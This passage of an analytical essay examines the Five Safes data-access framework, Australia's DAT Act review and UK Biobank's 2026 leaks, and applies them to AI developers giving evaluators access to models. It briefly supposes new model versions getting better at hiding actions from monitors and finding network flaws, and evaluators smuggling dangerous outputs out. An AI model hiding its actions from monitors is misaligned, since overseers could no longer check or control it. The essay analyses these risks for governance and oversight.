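They work through the case of a user whom nobody has vetted thoroughly, and ask whether the other four dimensions could compensate:

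- Projects: the user writes the project description herself, so a dishonest user can describe a harmless study and carry out a different one.
- Settings: a user who works remotely can record her screen and extract the data from the recording. A supervised room is much stronger, but she can still memorise a little, and such rooms normally admit only well-vetted people anyway.
- Outputs: unless the custodian controls everything that leaves, she can publish without submitting her results for checking.
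- Data: removing detail does not depend on her honesty, but the custodian may overestimate how much protection it has gained.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that harm occurs only if all five controls fail, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that the people control fails when the custodian admits a dishonest user, and that such a user always defeats the project, setting and output controls too. Only the data control still works separately:

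0.1 (people) × 0.1 (data) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

The individual controls look the same on paper, but the risk is a thousand times higher. The table adds two variations.

| Assumption | Chance that all five controls fail |
|---|---|
| The five fail independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| A dishonest user also defeats the project, setting and output controls | 1 in 100 |
| As in the second row, but the setting still stops nine dishonest users in ten | 1 in 1,000 |
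| As in the second row, but with no data control at all | 1 in 10 |

The third row shows the value of a control that works against a dishonest user. In the second row, a longer project form or an extra rule about outputs would add no protection, because the dishonest user gets past both.

Green and Ritchie already accept that the dimensions depend on one another, and they criticise Tam's statistical analysis for assuming otherwise. Bailie and Gong describe the dimensions as related yet independent, in the sense that a change in one need not affect the others, and say that a custodian can relax some controls if it tightens others. The framework's defenders differ, at least in their wording. Accepting the dependence does not answer the objection to the equaliser analogy, because stricter controls on the setting make up for a doubtful user only if they still work when the user is dishonest.

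Bailie and Gong also suggest that, instead of adding up risks, a custodian could use surveys and interviews to find out whether people would regard a flow of information as appropriate. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the critics' argument, whether or not the argument is valid. It would be worth doing, but people who are asked whether they approve of a flow will probably want to know how likely a leak is, and answering them raises the original problem again.

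The critics also exaggerate when they treat the framework as a house of cards, in which one failed safeguard undermines the rest. Open data relies on anonymisation alone, so failing to vet users doesn't weaken its protection. Dependence between safeguards can also help the custodian. The critics give the example of people who look up a neighbour out of curiosity when they don't expect to get caught, and regular audits of the setting make such misuse less likely. The critics also find it hard to see how a failed project review would undermine the vetting of people.

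How well the framework's controls compensate for one another depends on the kind of failure. If a careless researcher leaves a revealing cell in a table, the output check still works, and a good checker will probably catch the error. The equaliser is therefore a reasonable picture for mistakes, which are the most common breaches by academic users. When a user is dishonest, one failure can undermine the other controls, so the house of cards is closer to the truth. A custodian should assess the two cases separately, but the framework does not ask for this.

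The fourth row of the table resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the data control is deliberately minimal. If a dishonest evaluator can also get past the project, setting and output controls, the developer is relying entirely on its vetting. The developer needs at least one other control that a team member could not get past, most obviously the setting.

An agent can also cause several controls to fail at once, because a new version may be better at finding flaws in a network, better at hiding its actions from a monitor, and more useful to an evaluator who wants to misuse it. Even if each control passed its test with the previous version, the developer has to retest them together against the new one.

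### Proposals for more safes

Some writers have tried to fix the framework by adding more "safes". Green and Ritchie list five additions from the Australian Computer Society: safe organisations, safe lifecycle, safe outcomes, safe use and safe response, which covers dealing with accidents. A British health data group suggested "safe return", so that doctors could receive results about their own patients. Groos and van Veen proposed "safe law", arguing that compliance with the law is an absolute requirement.

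Green and Ritchie are unconvinced by the proposed extra headings. Projects, outputs, outcomes and use overlap, so a committee would struggle to say which question it was answering, and more headings could bring back the turf wars that the framework was supposed to end. Culnane and colleagues argue that adding levels to an unsound framework doesn't make it sounder and may increase false confidence. Both objections to new headings seem right to me, but lifecycle and response address real gaps, which a custodian could cover with a review date and an incident plan.

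Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation has also called for the framework to be revised. Green and Ritchie mention the regulator's earlier finding that organisations' commitment to the Five Safes can vary when a public body imposes it on them.

For AI access, the lifecycle and response proposals are the most useful, because new versions are released often and agents can do harm within minutes. The Computer Society's critique raised AI systems as a new problem as early as 2019. Green and Ritchie report a debate over whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs, and leave open a separate dimension for autonomous systems. As with containment, reading the existing headings more broadly is probably enough, provided a named person is accountable for each addition.

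### What happened to the Act

In 2023, Green and Ritchie expected Australia's project to become a benchmark because of its scale. But two years later, Stephen King, the independent reviewer who conducted the statutory review, found that the Act had not achieved its objectives. The government tabled his report in March 2026, according to the law firm Maddocks' *To share or not to share, DAT is the question* (2026).

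The Act was little used. Parties had registered eight agreements under it, all between federal bodies and all to build one collection, the National Disability Data Asset. Custodians had agreed to no other request, and even the agencies behind the disability collection said they would stop using the Act for it. An informal survey of 19 agencies in June 2024 found more than 11,000 data-sharing agreements outside the Act, though some may have predated it. The commissioner's office had about 40 staff and a budget of A$16.7 million for 2024–25.

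King blames the design of the law. An agreement might have to satisfy nearly 70 requirements, many of which applied only in certain circumstances, so the parties first had to work out which ones did. Custodians could avoid this work by using older laws they knew well, or by refusing to share. Where several bodies controlled the same data, each had a veto. Custodians also had little to gain from agreeing, because the benefits of sharing go to the researcher and the public, while the custodian does the work and takes the blame if something goes wrong.

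By September 2025, 40 organisations had passed the commissioner's accreditation checks, but accreditation gave them no right to any data. Monash University reported that agencies would not use its accredited secure environment and sent its researchers to a different one. Some of its researchers waited three months for an answer under the Act and then had to apply again through the agency's own process.

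Hardly any data was shared under the Act, which is a different fault from the one the critics predicted. They feared that the framework would let data out with weak protection. The commissioner had received no complaints about sharing under the Act, but eight agreements between government bodies are far too few to show that the protection was good or to test the critics' main objections.

King recommends keeping the five principles, which most of the organisations he consulted consider suitable for assessing risk. He objects to the detailed rules the Act surrounds them with, which stop them from working as principles. For example, a rule on settings might require a particular government IT standard, while a principle would let the custodian choose a system and show that it was sound. The original bill was also supposed to rest on principles, but people worried that it would leave them uncertain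 about what to do, and King expects them to ask for detail again.

That worry connects the review with the critics' first objection. The framework does not set its own standards, and officials who risk blame for a wrong decision naturally want somebody to set them. The law is then likely to be either so vague that custodians are afraid to use it or so precise that they find it too much trouble. Practical guidance with worked examples, which King favours, may avoid both problems, but Australia has not yet shown that this works.

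He also recommends that custodians agree to share by default, refuse only on reasonable grounds and face review when they refuse. A "safe harbour" would protect a custodian that followed the rules from liability for a user's misconduct. Without the main reforms, he would let the Act lapse on 1 April 2027. In mid-2026, the government was still considering its response, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*.

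A law that applied the five questions to AI access could fail in the same way. If developers kept an unlimited right to refuse, evaluators could earn accreditation and still never get access to a model. Detailed rules would also go out of date quickly, since a list of required filters or tests written for one generation of models might not cover what the next can do.

King's default of agreeing to share would be risky for a model without safeguards, because a mistake could help somebody build a weapon. A duty to give reasons and an independent appeal would be easier to justify. A safe harbour would remove one reason to refuse but also one reason to take care, so a developer should have to show that it had tested its controls on the current version before claiming it.

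Any such scheme would also need a deadline for assessing requests. Custodians under the Australian Act took an average of 39 days to assess one. At that pace, a developer that plans to release a model in six weeks would have three days left for the evaluation.

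## UK Biobank's leaks and the framework as reassurance

Custodians shared almost nothing under Australia's Act, whereas UK Biobank shared data widely and some of it leaked. UK Biobank is a British health charity that also describes its access rules in terms of the Five Safes. It holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers, and *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data. Some of those researchers accidentally put participants' records on public websites, and in April 2026 records appeared for sale.

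### What leaked, and how

The accidental leaks came from the good scientific practice of publishing computer code. Journals encourage this, and UK Biobank says that during 2025 some researchers increasingly included participants' records with their code. The charity now scans code-sharing sites every day. It also suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless with the data.

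The sales were deliberate. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's Oversight Committee investigated, and UK Biobank (2026) published its report in June. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer the records of individuals:

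- One listing described records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital, who was not registered on the hospital's project, had used a registered colleague's login to export data.
- A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital, also unregistered, had exported data through a registered researcher's account.
- The origin of the third is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project in Shanghai.

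The records contained no names or addresses. Computing's *UK Biobank data listed for sale in China in apparent breach* reports that they may have included gender, age, month and year of birth, lifestyle factors and biological measurements. Alibaba removed the listings, and according to DW, a minister told Parliament that no buyers were thought to have paid. Much of this account comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not verify it independently.

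From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete them when the project ended. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to researchers in 2021, made it the default in mid-2024, and marked the data files there as non-downloadable. But researchers still needed to take their results away, and nobody checked what they took. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered tables of participants' records and then exported them.

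UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved and closed the platform on 23 April. In *A message to our participants*, Collins, the charity's chief executive, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit is a weak control because results can be bigger than the data. A table with 40 characters on each of 500,000 participants is about 20 megabytes. A genetic study that reports 50 characters on each of 10 million variants produces 500 megabytes, so a limit that allowed those results to be exported would also allow the table of participant data.

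The committee asked for more, including keeping the platform closed until UK Biobank checks outputs, probably by hand at first. It also recommended an outside security review, a dedicated security team, and audits of whether researchers had deleted old downloads. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that UK Biobank planned a phased reopening from September.

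### Five true statements

An annex to the committee's report describes how UK Biobank applied the Five Safes, with one line for each dimension. The table shows those lines beside the events.

| Dimension | UK Biobank's account | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Researchers receive de-identified data | Sellers offered detailed records of individuals, without names |
| Projects | Only approved health research in the public interest gets access | Sellers got data through approved projects |
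| People | UK Biobank vets all researchers | In two cases, an unregistered person used a registered researcher's account |
| Settings | A contract sets strict security requirements | Users broke the contract, and the platform let them export altered records |
| Outputs | UK Biobank reviews all researchers' publications | Nobody reviewed the files that left the platform |

The statements in the middle column may all be accurate, but the measures they describe offer much less protection than a reader might assume. At the ONS, "safe outputs" means that staff check results before they leave the secure environment. At UK Biobank it meant reading the paper afterwards, which would not reveal that someone had sold a file.

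A volunteer would have struggled to spot the difference. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, from another large British health study, also lists de-identified data and thorough review of researchers. Two organisations can give nearly the same answers under a Five Safes heading even when one has far stronger controls.

### The charge of governance theatre

In September 2026, five months after the listings, UK Biobank was still telling the public that it used the Five Safes framework. Green and Ritchie's *Performing trustworthiness: governance theatre versus governance maturity* (*Data & Policy*, 2026) criticises such claims as largely performative. Roughly, governance theatre is displaying the signs of careful practice, while mature governance has working controls behind those signs.

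*Trust without safeguards*, an article on the BMJ's website, gives a practical way to tell them apart. Researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, so a mature custodian gives them access to the data but has someone independent review their results before release. The article calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services because it left confidentiality largely to individual researchers.

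Ritchie's presence among the critics matters because he devised the framework. He and Green had previously answered complaints about box-ticking by blaming bad implementation, a defence that is hard to assess unless they are willing to identify bad implementations, of which UK Biobank is a prominent one. But as the framework's inventor, Ritchie has an obvious interest in blaming its users, so his authority should not settle the question.

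UK Biobank's own report supports much of the charge. The charity had no output check, and its monitoring missed all the listings. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data after their contracts ended. In March, before the sales came to light, the campaign group medConfidential had written in its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that "Trustworthiness must be demonstrated, not asserted or demanded".

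### UK Biobank's defence

The charity's main defence is that in 2012 the software behind today's secure platforms was not available and downloading was the normal way to share research data. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records Lord Vallance, a government minister, telling the House of Lords that UK Biobank was "at the forefront of protection" when it started. The charity also argues that checking exports by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, because nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month. It was already buying an automated system when the listings appeared.

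This is a reasonable defence of the decisions made in 2012. The ONS already had a supervised laboratory, but it served British academics working on survey files, which is a much smaller job. The defence is weaker for the years after 2021, when UK Biobank had a platform but still let people take files off it without checking them.

In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until an output check was in place. This is especially awkward for the charity because it shows that all three knew the check was missing and thought this too risky for GP records, while researchers could still use other health records on the same platform.

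UK Biobank also says the leaks did little harm. In reply to a *Guardian* report about the code-sharing sites, Collins (2026) told participants there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified" in 14 years. Rocher and Morley respond that UK Biobank has played down the exposure and that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification.

A rough calculation supports them. If participants' birth dates are spread evenly over 30 years, there are 720 combinations of birth month, birth year and sex, with about 700 people in each. If a neighbour knows that a woman took part, and knows four more unrelated facts about her that are each true of one participant in ten, the expected number of other people who match is only 0.07. The neighbour can be fairly sure which record is hers, and has no reason to tell UK Biobank, so the lack of known cases is limited reassurance. The committee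 says hard evidence on the risk is lacking and recommends commissioning outside research.

### Why "Five Safes compliant" has no fixed meaning

An organisation can only comply with a standard it could fail to meet, and the Five Safes sets no such standard. Its dimensions are scales that go down to no control at all, so a custodian can describe even a reckless plan under the five headings.

Official language blurs this. *The Five Safes Framework*, on the UK government's website, calls the framework both a set of principles and "best practice", and the second term sounds like something an auditor could check. Ritchie and Green report that major British research funders require bidders to "address" the Five Safes in their data management plans, but a bidder can do that with bad answers. Progress Educational Trust reports that the government has also published new guidance on human genomic data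 that focuses on the framework. Whether the guidance helps will depend on whether it sets the levels of control that the framework leaves open.

Ritchie and Green illustrate this with the mock governance plan mentioned earlier, in which the custodian skips the ethics review and gives the data only to people it trusts. It leaves all the detail in because staff recognised nobody in the file, and concludes that the outputs must be safe too. The plan covers all five dimensions but protects nobody, because every answer depends on the custodian's confidence in itself or its friends.

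The middle column below gives an AI equivalent, an invented policy for outside evaluators. The right-hand column, also invented, rewrites each promise so that people could tell if the developer broke it.

| Dimension | Policy with no enforceable control | Promise that somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | We support research that makes AI safer and benefits society | We reject proposals only on the grounds listed here, and give written reasons within ten working days |
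| People | We work with trusted experts who share our values | Each person has an account tied to a hardware key, and we close the account of anyone who shares it |
| Settings | Evaluators use secure systems that follow industry best practice | Before each evaluation, a named engineer tests the isolation of the environment and records the result |
| Data | Evaluators receive the level of access appropriate to their work | Teams testing for dangerous capabilities receive a version without safeguards |
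| Outputs | We encourage evaluators to share their findings responsibly | We cut only hazards and trade secrets, and mark each cut in the published report |

A developer could reject every critic, or email the weights to a friend, without breaking the policy in the middle column. The policy's wording is fairly realistic, since the EU's code of practice also relies on "appropriate", although the code adds a definition and some specific duties. The promises in the right column could still be too weak or badly chosen, but an outsider could check whether the developer had kept them.

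### Criteria with evidence attached

Data custodians can already use SATRE, the Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, which is more specific than the Five Safes. It lists detailed criteria for secure research facilities and includes tools that operators can use to assess themselves. Facilities in Britain, elsewhere in Europe, and in Latin America have begun to adopt it.

Rules published by individual facilities show why specific criteria are useful. UK LLC's *The Five Safes* (2025), from another British research environment, uses the same five headings as UK Biobank but says under "safe data" that the environment holds no direct identifiers and no free-text fields that could include personal details. The table suggests evidence for each of those two rules and for the output review described in *Trust without safeguards*. These suggestions are illustrations, not SATRE's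 wording.

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| No direct identifiers, such as names or dates of birth | A list of every column in the files, and a search of the contents by someone who did not prepare them |
| No free-text fields that could include personal details | The type of each column and its longest entry |
| Independent review of results before release | A log of each file, its reviewer and the decision, with the results of tests using planted files |

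A volunteer who read "safe data: data are de-identified" would have little to ask next. The first two criteria would let her ask for the list of columns, and a single column of doctors' notes would show that the operator was wrong.

No regulator backs SATRE, and an operator that assesses itself can score itself too generously. Its criteria were also written for data facilities, so they would need additions to cover an AI agent that attacks other people's systems or a developer that refuses access to its critics. A developer could still borrow SATRE's method of writing each control as a requirement that can be failed and stating what evidence would show that the requirement was met.

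### Questions for an AI developer

UK Biobank's experience suggests five tests for a developer that says its access scheme follows the Five Safes. One is whether the developer has said what would make it refuse access. The agreement on GP records had force because it named a missing control and barred release of the records until that control existed. A developer could promise not to give an evaluator a model without safeguards until someone has tested whether the environment is isolated. The developer also controls who may examine its product, so it should list its grounds for rejecting an evaluator. A reader can then ask for examples of both kinds of refusal. If the developer has never withheld a model and can't say which of its rules a rejected critic failed to meet, the conditions probably have little effect.

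The developer should also have evidence that its controls work. UK Biobank marked its original files as non-downloadable, but a user could alter the records and export them as results. A tester playing a dishonest researcher could have demonstrated this in an afternoon. An AI developer could ask a member of staff to log in with a colleague's account or smuggle a dangerous transcript out of the evaluation room. Suppose that the checkers catch all 30 of 30 attempts. If they really missed one attempt in ten, the chance of such a perfect score would be:

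0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%

The true miss rate is therefore probably below 10% for attempts of that kind, though a cleverer smuggler might do better.

Someone outside the organisation needs to check that evidence. UK Biobank relied heavily on annual reports in which each institution declared that it was following the contract. The contract allowed audits, and the committee now wants UK Biobank to use them to check that old downloads have been deleted. The committee's members came largely from UK Biobank's other committees, and the charity's general counsel was its secretary, but it also hired an independent risk expert, who pointed out that without the anonymous tip-off the charity might never have learned of the sales. Outside evaluators who already work inside AI companies could examine the access scheme as well as the models. They could check which teams have received a version without safeguards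 and whether any accounts stay open after an evaluation ends.

Reassessment is a harder test because each change can look small. In 2012, UK Biobank gave researchers specific datasets to answer a question they had stated in advance. In 2016–17 it began releasing broader datasets for exploratory work, and applications from abroad rose substantially. Projects became vaguer, users more numerous and the data more revealing, but the control on settings stayed the same, and researchers went on downloading the data. New AI models can change the risk even when the data stay the same, and the committee wants the re-identification research to take these models into account.

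An AI developer may go through a comparable change with a single release. It should therefore publish a dated assessment for each new model, listing the controls it retested and those it carried over from the previous model.

Finally, a reader can ask what has gone wrong. UK Biobank deserves credit for naming the hospitals in its report, admitting that it took too long to tell participants, and giving the number of institutions that had not confirmed deletion. A developer that reports no failures may have excellent controls or may not be looking, so it should also say how each failure was found. Suppose outsiders report ten leaks, and the developer's monitoring had already caught four of them. The monitoring then probably catches about 40% of leaks of that kind, and there are likely others that nobody has found. UK Biobank's monitoring had caught none of the three listings.
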